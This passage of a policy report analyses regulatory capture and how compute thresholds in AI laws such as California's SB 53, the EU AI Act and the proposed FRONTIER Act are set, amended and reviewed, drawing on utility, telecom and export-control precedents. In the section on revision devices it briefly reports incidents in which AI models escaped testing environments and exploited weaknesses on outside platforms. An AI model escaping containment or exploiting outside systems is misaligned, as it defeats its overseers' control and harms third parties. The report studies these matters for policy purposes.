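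Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, from strong capture, where the public would do better to abolish or completely replace it. A weakly captured threshold therefore needs repair, and evidence of industry influence is not by itself a reason to scrap the law.

### Why Stigler expected capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation usually serves the industry it covers.

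1. Government can force people to do things, which no company can lawfully do alone.
2. An industry can profit from that power. Government can subsidise it, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product or fix its prices.
3. Most voters lose only a little from any one of these favours, so learning about it costs them more than it is worth. They also choose representatives on many issues at once.
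4. Political parties need votes and money, and an industry with enough at stake will supply both.
5. Industries therefore obtain most regulation themselves, and it works mainly for their benefit.

Stigler thought industries would usually rather have barriers against rivals than cash, because new firms would arrive to share the cash. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938.

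He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. States allowed heavier four-wheeled trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances (and so competed less with trucks) and where roads were better. Together these factors explained about half the variation between states. A second test, on when states began to license 11 occupations, did worse, and more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant.

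The truck result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a legislature with no interest in railways would still allow heavier trucks on better roads. Carpenter and Moss object more generally to inferring a law's purpose from who gained by it. They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that every regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners will find some.

Stigler's premises fit AI only partly. Frontier developers are few and have much at stake, as he would expect of a successful lobby, but their opponents are organised too. More than 50 organisations registered support for California's SB 53, while nine opposed it or asked for changes. Stigler also noticed that politics tends to favour an industry's smaller firms. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%. The state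 AI laws follow the same pattern, exempting developers with under $500 million in revenue from the heavier duties.

### How information can overwhelm an agency

In Stigler's account, industries pay for the regulation they want. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how one side can dominate a rule without anyone planning it. American agencies must consider everything that people submit about a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit the length or complexity of submissions. Courts may overturn a rule if the agency overlooked an important point, so companies submit every argument they have and the agency answers at similar length. Groups with little money can't afford to keep reading, so they drop out. The agency is left with detailed submissions only from the companies, which are also the most likely to sue.

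Wagner and two colleagues counted the recorded contacts between the Environmental Protection Agency and outsiders before it published proposed rules on toxic air pollution. The average rule involved 153 contacts with industry, nine with state and local regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. The agency didn't have to record these early contacts, so the true numbers may be higher. In an interview that Wagner quotes, a company official described spending about nine months on a 300-page draft regulation and giving it to the agency before the official process had really started. The official thought the draft had "a tremendous impact".

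The number of contacts doesn't show that the rules were bad. Factory engineers know things about their equipment that regulators need to learn, and some of those 153 contacts presumably improved the rule. Carpenter and Moss would not call the result capture if nobody meant to shut out the other side. But the public can lose just as much, and punishing dishonest officials won't help, because the process Wagner describes also influences honest ones.

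An AI regulator would be easy to overwhelm in this way. Developers could send it thousands of pages of test results, and few outside groups could afford the specialists and computing time to check them.

### Where a threshold is exposed

The level of a threshold attracts the most attention, but a group can often get the same result by influencing a less visible choice.

| Choice | How a group could gain | What an outsider can check |
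|---|---|---|
| Metric | A revenue test spares a developer with huge training runs and few sales | Which developers a different metric would cover |
| Forecast data | A company supplies only the figures that favour its forecast | Whether opponents can reproduce the forecast |
| Level | The line falls just above one company's next model | Which models lie between the old line and the new |
| Power to amend | The law allows changes in one direction only, or none | Who gains if the number never moves |
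| Staffing | The office can't examine what companies send it | Its budget and pay, and where its staff worked before |

Suppose a model took 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP to train, including 2 × 10^25 used to generate synthetic data. If the regulator stops counting synthetic data, the total falls to 9 × 10^25 and the model drops below the American threshold, even though the number in the statute hasn't changed.

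### California's lost amending power

An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation. According to a California Legislature analysis, any updated definition would have had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and accepted standards, and still apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. In September 2025 the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, accepted amendments that removed this power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year and the legislature decides whether to make them.

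The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists this change among several made "to address opposition concerns". Other changes dropped the independent audits due to start in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

One possible standard for the public interest is the advice of Bommasani and colleagues, whose report the bill was meant to implement. They wanted mechanisms for updating both the numbers and the metrics. Yearly recommendations are a weaker mechanism of this kind, and Reason Foundation doubts that the department can persuade the legislature. So there is a fair case that policy moved away from the public interest.

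It is less clear that it moved towards the industry. A definition that is hard to change helps developers if training becomes more efficient and dangerous models fall below the threshold, but hurts them if hundreds of ordinary models exceed it, because the Attorney General can no longer grant relief.

There is even less evidence of intent. In CalMatters' hearing transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025), Wiener says the amendments followed intensive work with "stakeholders including the administration". A witness for Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also describes negotiations with stakeholders and the administration. Neither says who wanted the Attorney General's power removed or why. The committee quotes a long letter from three trade associations that still opposed the bill unless amended, but the quoted passages don't mention that power. There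 are also innocent explanations. Legislators may have wanted to keep the decision for themselves, or the governor's staff may have disliked letting the official who enforces a law also decide whom it covers.

The opponents clearly won concessions, some of which probably weakened the law. Calling this capture would require the drafts, letters and meeting records from that summer, as well as evidence of a repeated pattern. The kind to look for here is what Carpenter and Moss call "corrosive capture", in which companies weaken rules instead of using them against rivals.

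### The European threshold

In January 2025, France asked the European Commission to update the EU's threshold by 2 August, when the duties for the largest models would start to apply, according to *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). By July, both France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

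So the aim was to help particular companies, but that alone doesn't establish capture. A government may sincerely believe that its citizens benefit from having AI developers at home. There were also other reasons to revise the threshold, and experts including Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, supported doing so. The threshold remains at 10^25 FLOP, and in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

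Unless the policy changes, there is no capture of the threshold to prove. If the Commission raises the threshold, the important evidence will be what French and German developers asked their governments for and how the Commission chose the new figure. A threshold just above the largest model that a French or German company plans to train would deserve suspicion if the Commission gave no argument for why danger begins there, but not if it based the figure on published tests of the newly exempt models.

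### The proposed American office

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would carry out most of the FRONTIER Act. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the main rules, including those for licensing the organisations that inspect developers, and would also review the thresholds. Yet the bill creates the post in a single line of its definitions. It authorises no money for the office, gives it no special power to hire experts and lets it charge few fees.

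An earlier draft gave broadly the same work to CAISI, the Commerce Department's existing centre for AI standards and testing. It authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre pay technical experts above the normal civil-service scale. Critics of the new version expect the new office to be unprepared and underpowered. They also note that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint its head without the Senate confirmation that the department's other under secretaries need.

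The resources shrank between the drafts, and it is hard to see how the public benefits from an office that can't read the reports it receives. Developers might benefit, though a slow licensing office could also delay the inspections they need. There is no evidence of who removed the money or at whose request. Careless drafting is a plausible explanation, since the bill also contains broken cross-references. Congress can still add the funding. If it doesn't, the office will depend on what developers tell it, and Wagner's process could occur without any deliberate effort by the industry.

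### Large developers and safety groups

Some people suspect large AI developers of the opposite strategy, supporting regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals more. Good rules can have this effect too. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises examples from the economist Sam Peltzman: large drug companies can bear the cost of proving that a medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small innovators, and the American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to close.

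Anthropic supported SB 53 and wrote that the bill would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. If so, the law would require little change from Anthropic, while a competitor without those practices would have to build them. But Anthropic also praised the bill in the same letter for exempting smaller companies, which suggests that it wasn't trying to keep them out.

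The trade associations came closer to asking for a burden on small rivals. They complained that the bill concentrated on large developers when small ones could also build dangerous models. They had taken the same position on a similar bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues, who had no obvious stake in the matter, later gave the same warning about thresholds based on company size. When neutral experts and interested companies hold the same position, regulators cannot infer the companies' motives from it. The final law kept duties light for small frontier developers, so it created no significant barrier to entry.

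Safety groups could also gain too much influence. They have an interest in being hired as evaluators and auditors, and they may worry about catastrophe more than the public does. They would probably influence regulators more through ideas than through money. Engstrom (2013) describes theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which officials gradually come to think like the group that keeps supplying their ideas. If a regulator hired most of its forecasters from a few like-minded organisations, it might stop noticing which of the forecasters' assumptions were open to dispute.

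SB 53 provides a small example of the overlap. In a passage on how soon AI might match human abilities, the committee's analysis cites *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, was a registered supporter of the bill. Ideally, the committee's staff would have pointed this out. But the citation is in a footnote, the same passage cites a sceptical newspaper article, and nothing in the bill depends on the scenario's dates. The September amendments also removed several provisions from the version that safety groups had sponsored, so the bill was moving away from what those groups wanted.

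Past accuracy helps to distinguish persuasion from capture, whichever group is under suspicion. A group whose forecasts keep proving right has earned its influence. If a group's forecasts have repeatedly been wrong, but officials still use them and the group is working to keep them in use, capture becomes a much more plausible explanation.

### Safeguards

Telecom and utility regulators have long tried to limit private influence, with mixed results. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the D.C. Circuit noted that broadcasters had met FCC staff privately about 18 times over proposed pay-television rules, cable companies about nine times, and public-interest groups not at all. For most proposed rules, the FCC now requires anyone who makes a private presentation to file a public summary, usually within two business days.

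Rules that require companies to disclose private meetings with regulators work only if companies obey them or violations are detected. In 2013 the president of California's utility commission met an executive of Southern California Edison in a Warsaw hotel, where they discussed how to divide the costs of the company's closed San Onofre nuclear plant. The commission approved a settlement on those costs in 2014. Edison did not report the meeting until 2015, although the rules required prompt disclosure, and the commission then fined it $16.7 million.

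An AI regulator should publish its contacts with developers, safety groups and other governments from the day it starts work on a threshold. Starting only when it publishes a proposal would leave out the period in which Wagner found the greatest imbalance. Officials should have to record meetings too, so that disclosure doesn't depend on companies alone.

Cooling-off periods address a different temptation by stopping officials from moving straight to a company they regulated. Carpenter and Moss mention an FCC commissioner who left to become a vice-president at Comcast after casting pivotal votes in a series of decisions that favoured the industry. They consider capture plausible but unproven in this case. A waiting period would have made the job less useful as a reward and protected an honest commissioner from suspicion.

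A long ban would hurt hiring more in AI than in other fields, because most people with the right skills work for developers or for the groups that criticise them. Hiring would be especially hard for an office that can't offer higher pay. The regulator could apply the strictest limits to the few officials who choose the threshold and lighter ones to the technical staff who run tests. New recruits should stay out of decisions about a former employer's forecasts for a year or two, whether they came from a developer or a safety group.

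Experts who submit forecasts should disclose who paid for them. Because Brattle named the wireless industry's trade association as its client, readers of its spectrum forecast knew who stood to gain from it. Experts should also disclose in-kind support, such as the free model access that AI companies give to METR. But disclosure can't show who is right. European broadcasters, for example, had an obvious motive for attacking the ITU's 2020 spectrum estimate, and their criticism was largely sound.

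Many American utility commissions are funded by fees on the companies they regulate. This spares taxpayers, but it doesn't make a commission independent if legislators can still cut its spending. For an AI office, a fee formula fixed for several years would be safer than a yearly negotiation. The formula should depend on revenue, because equal fees would take a larger share from smaller companies. If ten large developers split a $100 million budget equally, each would pay $10 million, which is 2% of revenue for a company just over California's $500 million revenue threshold.

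Publishing the forecasting model makes convenient assumptions harder to hide than they were in Georgia, where even the regulator's own experts lacked part of the company's software. But if a specialist needs six months to understand the model, publishing it mainly helps those who can afford to hire a specialist.

Bagley argues in *The Procedure Fetish* that procedural rules discourage capture less directly than lawyers tend to assume, and Wagner's work shows how they can make it worse. Wagner proposes limiting what participants can submit and letting agency staff write a first draft before interest groups get involved. Courts could also defer more to an agency that had heard from a balanced set of participants.

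Each party to a threshold decision could have 20 pages to state the number it wants, the evidence for it and who paid for the work, with the data in an appendix for others to check. The regulator would attach these statements to every later draft, along with a note of who asked for each change. If California's legislature had kept such a record in 2025, anyone could look up who asked to remove the Attorney General's power.

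## When to revise a threshold

Thresholds go out of date, and AI thresholds do so unusually fast. Regulators have four main ways to deal with this. A fixed review date sets a deadline for reconsidering the threshold. A reopener lets the threshold change before its term ends if a stated event occurs. Indexation adjusts the threshold automatically by a published formula, and an expiry date ends the rule unless someone renews it.

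These devices differ most in what happens if nobody acts. If a review is missed or a reopener goes unused, the old threshold stays in place. An indexed threshold keeps changing even if its formula no longer makes sense, and a rule that has expired no longer protects anyone.

### Four devices at work

Ofgem sets price controls for fixed terms, then resets them. The controls that began in 2013 lasted eight years. Ofgem then cut the term to five, partly because costs had been so hard to forecast over eight. The current controls for gas networks and electricity transmission run from April 2026 to March 2031. Companies know years ahead when their revenue may change, but these five-year controls took about three years to prepare, starting with consultation in 2023.

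Scheduling reviews of a number doesn't guarantee that it will stay the same between them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) lets American oil pipelines raise their rates each year by producer-price inflation plus or minus a percentage, which it reviews every five years. For the period from July 2021, it first chose plus 0.78%, then cut this to minus 0.21% in January 2022. A court struck down the cut in 2024 because FERC had not asked for public comment on it, and FERC restored plus 0.78%. For a pipeline with $100 million in annual revenue, the difference between the two figures changes annual revenue by about $1 million after one year and $5 million after five.

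Ofgem uses reopeners for costs it can't estimate at the start, such as protection against cyberattacks. A company usually applies during a set window and has to show that the change is large enough to matter. Each application starts a new argument about costs. In 2022 Ofgem created a faster route for 26 large transmission projects because the ordinary one would have delayed them. Companies have more reason to apply when their costs rise than when they fall, so Ofgem can trigger some reopeners itself. An AI developer would likewise be much more willing to ask for a higher threshold than a lower one, which is a reason to let outside evaluators request a review too.

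California's SB 53 has a yearly review but no reopener, and in 2026 events forced a wider review anyway. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations that followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Experts convened under an executive order advised on the recommendations, which include a power to order an emergency shutdown, limits on AI that designs its own successors, and baseline standards for all AI companies. The listed proposals do not include a new compute figure. Incidents can get a government's attention without a reopener, but the government then focuses on whatever went wrong, which may have nothing to do with the threshold.

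Indexation saves the effort of a new decision, but a flaw in the formula repeats every year. Ofgem raises the value of a network's assets with inflation, and customers pay a return on that value. It used to index the whole asset base, although companies had financed much of it with fixed-rate loans, which don't grow with inflation. Suppose a company owes £60 million at fixed rates, and inflation is 10% instead of the 2% Ofgem assumed. The assets behind those loans gain an extra £4.8 million, and the shareholders keep it all. This is how high inflation helped produce the £5 billion gain that Citizens Advice criticised. Ofgem changed its treatment of fixed-rate debt in the price controls that began in April 2026, several years after inflation rose sharply.

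American telecom law has a good example of an expiry date. In 1992 Congress banned most exclusive deals between cable operators and the channels they owned, and set the ban to end after ten years unless the FCC found it still necessary. The FCC renewed it in 2002 and 2007, then let it lapse in 2012. Each decision took a full proceeding, and cable companies challenged the second renewal in court. But the ban would end if the FCC did nothing, and to renew it the FCC had to examine how the market had changed.

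Expiry dates are more dangerous for rules that guard against catastrophe, because a distracted legislature can let a rule lapse by accident. The American statute behind many export controls lapsed in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in place.

| Device | If nobody acts | Cost in predictability | Cost in effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | The old number stays | Low until the review | High, but at known times |
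| Reopener | The old number stays | Nobody knows how long a number will last | A new case for each event |
| Indexation | The number keeps moving | Low if the formula uses public data | Low until the formula goes wrong |
| Expiry date | The rule ends | High near the deadline | A full case for each renewal |

### Broadband reviews that left the number alone

Since 1996 the FCC has had to report regularly on whether advanced internet access is reaching all Americans in a reasonable and timely way, and in 2008 Congress made the inquiry annual. To judge this, the FCC needs a minimum speed that counts as broadband.

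In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set its broadband benchmark at 200 kilobits per second in each direction, and it kept that figure through five reports. In July 2010 it raised the benchmark to 4 megabits per second (Mbps) for downloads and 1 Mbps for uploads. It moved to 25/3 Mbps in January 2015, kept that figure in every report from 2016 to 2021, and moved to 100/20 Mbps in March 2024. In August 2025 it proposed to keep 100/20 and drop a long-term goal of 1,000/500 Mbps. The FCC went about 11 years, then nearly five, then nine between changes, though it reviewed the subject far more often.

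One reason may be that the FCC's choice of benchmark influences whether it has a duty to act. If it finds that broadband is spreading too slowly, the law requires it to take immediate action, and under a higher benchmark more people count as lacking broadband. All three increases came in reports that found progress too slow. An AI regulator would likewise be tempted to consider its own workload when setting a threshold if covering more models obliged it to run more tests with the same staff.

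### Export limits on fast computers

The closest precedent for a compute threshold is the US limits on exports of fast computers, though these applied to a machine's speed rather than the total computation used to train a model. In 1997, after reports that Russian nuclear weapons laboratories had obtained American machines, Congress tightened the rules for about 50 countries, including China and Russia. Exporters had to notify the government before selling those countries any computer above 2,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). The president could raise that level, but had to justify the change in a report to Congress and wait 180 days before it took effect. In 2000 Congress cut the wait to 60 days.

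| President announced the change | Level for notice (MTOPS) | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| (set by the 1997 law) | 2,000 | February 1998 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | January 2000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | August 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | February 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | March 2001 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | March 2002 |

The level rose 95-fold in about four years. If chips doubled in speed every 18 months, they became only about six times faster in that time. Much of the rise probably came from the government no longer trying to control machines that were already common or that buyers could easily assemble. The waiting period gave Congress time to object, but it also meant that some levels were nearly obsolete by the time they took effect. For example, the 28,000 level applied for only a few weeks before 85,000 replaced it.

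None of these increases corrected the flaws in the unit of measurement. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that MTOPS was no longer a valid measure of computing capability. It also found the controls ineffective, because a buyer could link many smaller machines into a powerful one. The government raised the MTOPS level twice more before the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS in 2006 with a measure based on floating-point operations per second, weighted by processor type.

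The requirement to justify each change didn't ensure a careful review either. In 2002 the same auditors found that the president's report on the latest increase had not fully covered the points Congress required. Distillation and heavier use of inference could make training compute a less useful measure for AI, much as linking machines together did for MTOPS, and a review that considered only the threshold's value would miss this.

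### The European threshold since 2025

The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to amend the Act's threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The EU has set no date or formula for these changes, so the Commission largely decides when to make them.

The European Commission planned to brief national governments on an update to the training compute threshold at a meeting on 18 September 2025. Bertuzzi reported that it preferred to keep the update separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital rules. In October the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, published a study of how to measure and verify training compute in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*. In the study, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) proposed that the threshold be reviewed at regular intervals and that regulators and expert groups continually assess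 it.

According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission then added the subject to its list of priorities for 2026 and moved work on the broader criteria for systemic risk down the list. The Commission had still not committed itself by April, when Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the coming months.

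Meanwhile the EU amended the Act itself, a harder legal task. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. But the amended text as of 27 July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, still contains the figure of 10^25. When national representatives met on 18 November, the agenda included a review of technological developments, but Uuk mentions no new threshold in a summary of the meeting. The threshold has not changed in the almost two years since France asked for an update.

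The Commission has plausible reasons for leaving the matter open. The AI Office has only about 40 people in its safety unit, according to a New York Times report cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The higher threshold that France and Germany wanted would also have released some models from their duties just as enforcement was starting and after a summer of serious incidents. Keeping 10^25 may even be the right decision, but if the Commission announced it, it would have to give reasons that others could challenge. The delay also makes planning harder for companies. Since early 2025, a developer preparing a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP has not known whether the rules will still cover it.

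### What delay costs

If a regulator reviews a compute threshold every two years and the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, the largest run grows about 21-fold between reviews. If changing the threshold then takes a year of rulemaking and a 180-day wait like the one for computer exports, the largest run will have grown roughly 200-fold over the full three and a half years.

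The growth rate is disputed, so the table also uses 2.5, the yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold. The last column shows how much the compute needed to produce a fixed capability falls if algorithms improve by 1.8 to 5.3 times a year.

| Schedule | Time until a new number applies | Largest run grows, at 4.6 a year | At 2.5 a year | Compute for a fixed capability falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
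| Review every two years, instant change | 2 years | 21-fold | 6-fold | 3- to 28-fold |
| The same, plus a year of rulemaking and 180 days | 3.5 years | about 200-fold | 25-fold | 8- to 340-fold |
| Yearly review, six months of rulemaking | 1.5 years | 10-fold | 4-fold | 2- to 12-fold |

The two kinds of change require opposite revisions. A regulator has to raise the threshold to follow the frontier or keep the number of covered models manageable, but has to lower it to keep covering a particular dangerous capability. A law that only orders a regulator to keep its threshold "up to date" doesn't settle whether to raise or lower it.

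Raising the threshold has less effect than one might expect. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 27 above 10^27, so a tenfold increase would cut the number of covered models by about two thirds. The 54 models no longer covered might include some that caused concern when the threshold was new.

A regulator can allow for delay by setting a threshold for the middle of the period when it will apply, instead of for the day staff collected the data. On the two-year schedule with rulemaking and a wait, that midpoint comes two and a half years after data collection. To keep the same ratio to the largest run, the threshold would have to be 45 times the one based on the collected data if growth is 4.6-fold a year, but only ten times if growth is 2.5-fold. Because this correction depends on the same disputed forecast, shortening the process is more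 reliable than refining the correction.

California's yearly review is quicker in principle, but the legislature has to pass a bill to act on the recommendations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives 1 June 2026 as the deadline for public input to the first set, which is due by 1 January 2027. At 4.6-fold a year, the largest run grows about 2.4-fold in those seven months. An ordinary California bill passed in 2027 takes effect on 1 January 2028, 19 months after the input deadline, when the largest run would be about 11 times bigger.

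A review can also take place before much evidence is available. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies, but the law had been in force for only five months when the period for public input closed. METR published its findings on the acceleration at Anthropic five months after that. A regulator could keep the yearly review date and still accept new evidence until a few weeks before it reports.

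### Letting the threshold move by itself

A formula would avoid most of this delay. Kumar and Manning describe one in which the regulator checks the size of the largest existing model every three months. Oversight then covers any new model at least a tenth that size until the next check.

This rule produces their steady median of 14 to 16 new models a year. A narrower band, within a factor of about three, would cover six to eight, and a wider one, within a factor of about 30, would cover 20 to 24. A regulator could choose the band to suit the size of its staff. But under a fixed threshold of 10^26, the median number of new models rises from 17 in 2026 to 34 in 2028.

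The actual count could vary much more than the medians do. The 90% range runs from six or seven models a year to as many as 35. Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023 and got medians of 12, 9, 9 and 9, while the actual numbers of models within a factor of ten of the largest were 7, 19, 16 and 11. A regulator that had hired for nine models would have been badly understaffed in 2021.

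The more serious problem is that a model can fall outside the rules without becoming any safer. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which puts the threshold at 5 × 10^25, and a smaller developer is planning a model of 6 × 10^25, which the rules would cover. A year later, the largest model takes 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP and the threshold rises to 2.3 × 10^26. The smaller developer can now train the same model with no duties, and better algorithms will probably have made a model trained with that much compute more capable.

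Kumar and Manning acknowledge that whether this matters depends on where the danger comes from. An older model may become less useful for some cyberattacks as the frontier advances, if defenders use the newest models to find and repair weaknesses. But a better frontier model doesn't make people less vulnerable to a biological weapon that an older one could help build.

The US AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule issued in January 2025, tied its adjustment more closely to the actual risk. It controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but exempted any model trained with less compute than the largest open-weight model, on the grounds that withholding a closed model achieves little if anyone can download one that is at least as powerful. The Commerce Department abandoned the framework that May, before companies had to comply, so nobody knows how well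 the adjustment would have worked. The adjustment also assumed that compute is a fair guide to which of two models is more powerful, and efficient training methods could make it a worse guide.

Any formula needs an input that people trust. Ofgem can index to consumer prices because the national statistics office publishes them and no network company controls them. Nobody publishes an equally authoritative figure for the largest training run. Erben and colleagues discuss ways to check what developers declare, such as comparing hardware-based estimates with estimates based on the model's parameters, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. With good checks, an index based on the largest run could work. An index that lowered the threshold as algorithms improved would be much harder to defend, because the regulator would have to rule on the disputed rate of improvement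 before writing the formula.

A moving threshold also makes it harder for developers to plan. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to a training run, before training starts. At that point, a developer can't be sure whether its model will exceed a threshold that a competitor's model may change before the run ends. California's review has to cover whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. All three criteria favour a fixed number, or at least one that doesn't change for a model once its training begins.

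The relative threshold is better suited to rationing expensive work, such as outside testing, than to deciding who must report at all. A regulator could test only models within a factor of ten of the largest while keeping a fixed threshold for reporting. It would then still receive reports on a model that dropped out of the testing group, and could return the model to that group if an evaluator found a dangerous capability.

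The fixed threshold would still need reviews like those Erben and colleagues propose, and the FCC's experience suggests that missing one should have a consequence. If the regulator missed a review, the law could lower the reporting threshold to a tenth of its level until the regulator published a reasoned decision. Developers would then have a reason to press for the review, and a missed deadline would lead to some extra reports. Letting the whole rule expire instead would reward anyone who wanted to be free of it.

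## Writing a threshold that can be updated

A regulator can revise a threshold only as far as the law permits. The law's amending clause determines who may change the threshold, in which direction, on what evidence and by when. These clauses differ widely, even among laws and bills that start from the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

### Five amending clauses

Under Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold by delegated act, a measure that amends non-essential parts of an EU law. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, so it could use test results alongside training compute. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block a delegated act within three months, and either can extend that period by another three months.

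California's legislature kept the power to decide whether to update its definitions. California's *Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* requires the California Department of Technology to send it recommendations every year, with no end date. The recommended definitions must fit models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which is a test of how advanced a model is, not how dangerous it is. They must also follow any federal definition as far as the state law's purposes allow. The department asks people not to put confidential information in its online form, so it won't receive developers' unpublished test results through the form.

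Section 3(f) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. An increase could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. This delay is odd, because companies don't need time to prepare for a reduction in their duties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, and shows the bill pending in committee. Targeted News Service reports that Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the six, released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow. The analysis below uses the July text.

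Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal took a stricter approach in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025. Any change to its threshold would need a joint resolution, which must pass both houses of Congress and go to the president for signature, so updating the threshold would be almost as hard as passing a new statute.

Rep. Nathaniel Moran's U.S. House bill, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), contains no numerical threshold. It would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" by regulation and to designate the models and developers that meet them. The bill would cover no model until the Secretary did this, so a missed deadline would leave the reporting duty without effect.

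| Law or bill | Who can change the threshold | Direction | Test | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either | Reflects the state of the art | "When necessary" |
| California SB 53 | Legislature, with yearly advice | Either | Fits models and developers at the frontier | First advice due by 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | Covers those that present catastrophic risk and no others | Review every two years, then 180 days' notice |
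| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Congress, by joint resolution | Either | Up to Congress | Up to Congress |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Secretary of Commerce | Either | Significant risk to national security or public safety | First rule within 180 days, no set reviews |

Moran's bill would also restrict the use of the useful evidence it produces. Developers would have to report dangerous capabilities and incidents within seven days, but governments could not use those reports to regulate the company that filed them, except to prevent a risk to public safety. It is unclear whether that exception would allow the Secretary to rely on the reports when lowering a threshold. The restriction may encourage companies to be candid, but it could also keep some of the best evidence out of that decision.

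### The raise-only clause

There are reasonable arguments for letting an official raise a threshold but not lower it. A start-up planning a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would know that only Congress could bring the model under the law. An official who could lower the threshold might keep extending the rules to smaller developers, perhaps because a larger caseload helps justify a larger budget. It is also reasonable to want elected legislators to approve new burdens, even if they let an official remove old ones. Finally, most of the changes regulators need may be increases. Presidents raised the export limit on fast computers five times in under three years and never lowered it.

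But future models may be dangerous even if they are trained with less compute. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considers the FRONTIER Act the most promising bill on frontier AI so far, but wants the Under Secretary to be able to lower the compute threshold as well as raise it. King argues that AI progress may not keep depending on ever larger training runs. If better algorithms made it possible to build a dangerous model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the Under Secretary could not lower the threshold to cover it.

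This is hard to reconcile with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary must choose the level "best calculated" to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest, and must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency, which usually call for a lower threshold. An official who concluded that the right number was 3 × 10^25 would have to publish a finding that no increase was warranted. Courts would be unlikely to read "increase" as permission to decrease the threshold.

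A raise-only clause also makes mistakes hard to undo. Suppose the Under Secretary raises the threshold to 10^27, and a model below it, at 4 × 10^26, then turns out to be dangerous. Repealing the regulation might restore the statutory figure of 10^26, but the clause doesn't mention repeal, and a developer could argue that repeal is a forbidden decrease. A careful official might therefore avoid raising the threshold, which would deny developers the relief the clause was supposed to offer.

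The bill partly addresses small models copied from large ones. Unless the Secretary of Commerce decides otherwise, an emergency order against a frontier model would also apply to later models trained largely on its outputs or weights. The order would not cover a small model developed independently. A state could not pass its own incident-reporting law to cover such a model either, because the bill's ban on new state reporting duties applies to incidents involving AI models of any size.

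As King points out, Congress could later replace the parts of the bill that depend on model size without disturbing the rest. But Congress may not act in time, which is why an amending clause is useful.

Other rules can provide most of the benefits of a raise-only clause. A minimum threshold in the statute would protect small developers, and a rule that fixed a model's status when training began would let companies plan. Requiring evidence of danger before lowering the threshold would restrain an overambitious official.

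### How much power legislators can delegate

The US Congress cannot tell an agency to regulate whichever AI models it likes. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a statute that delegates a decision must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied this test to the federal programme that subsidises telephone and internet service.

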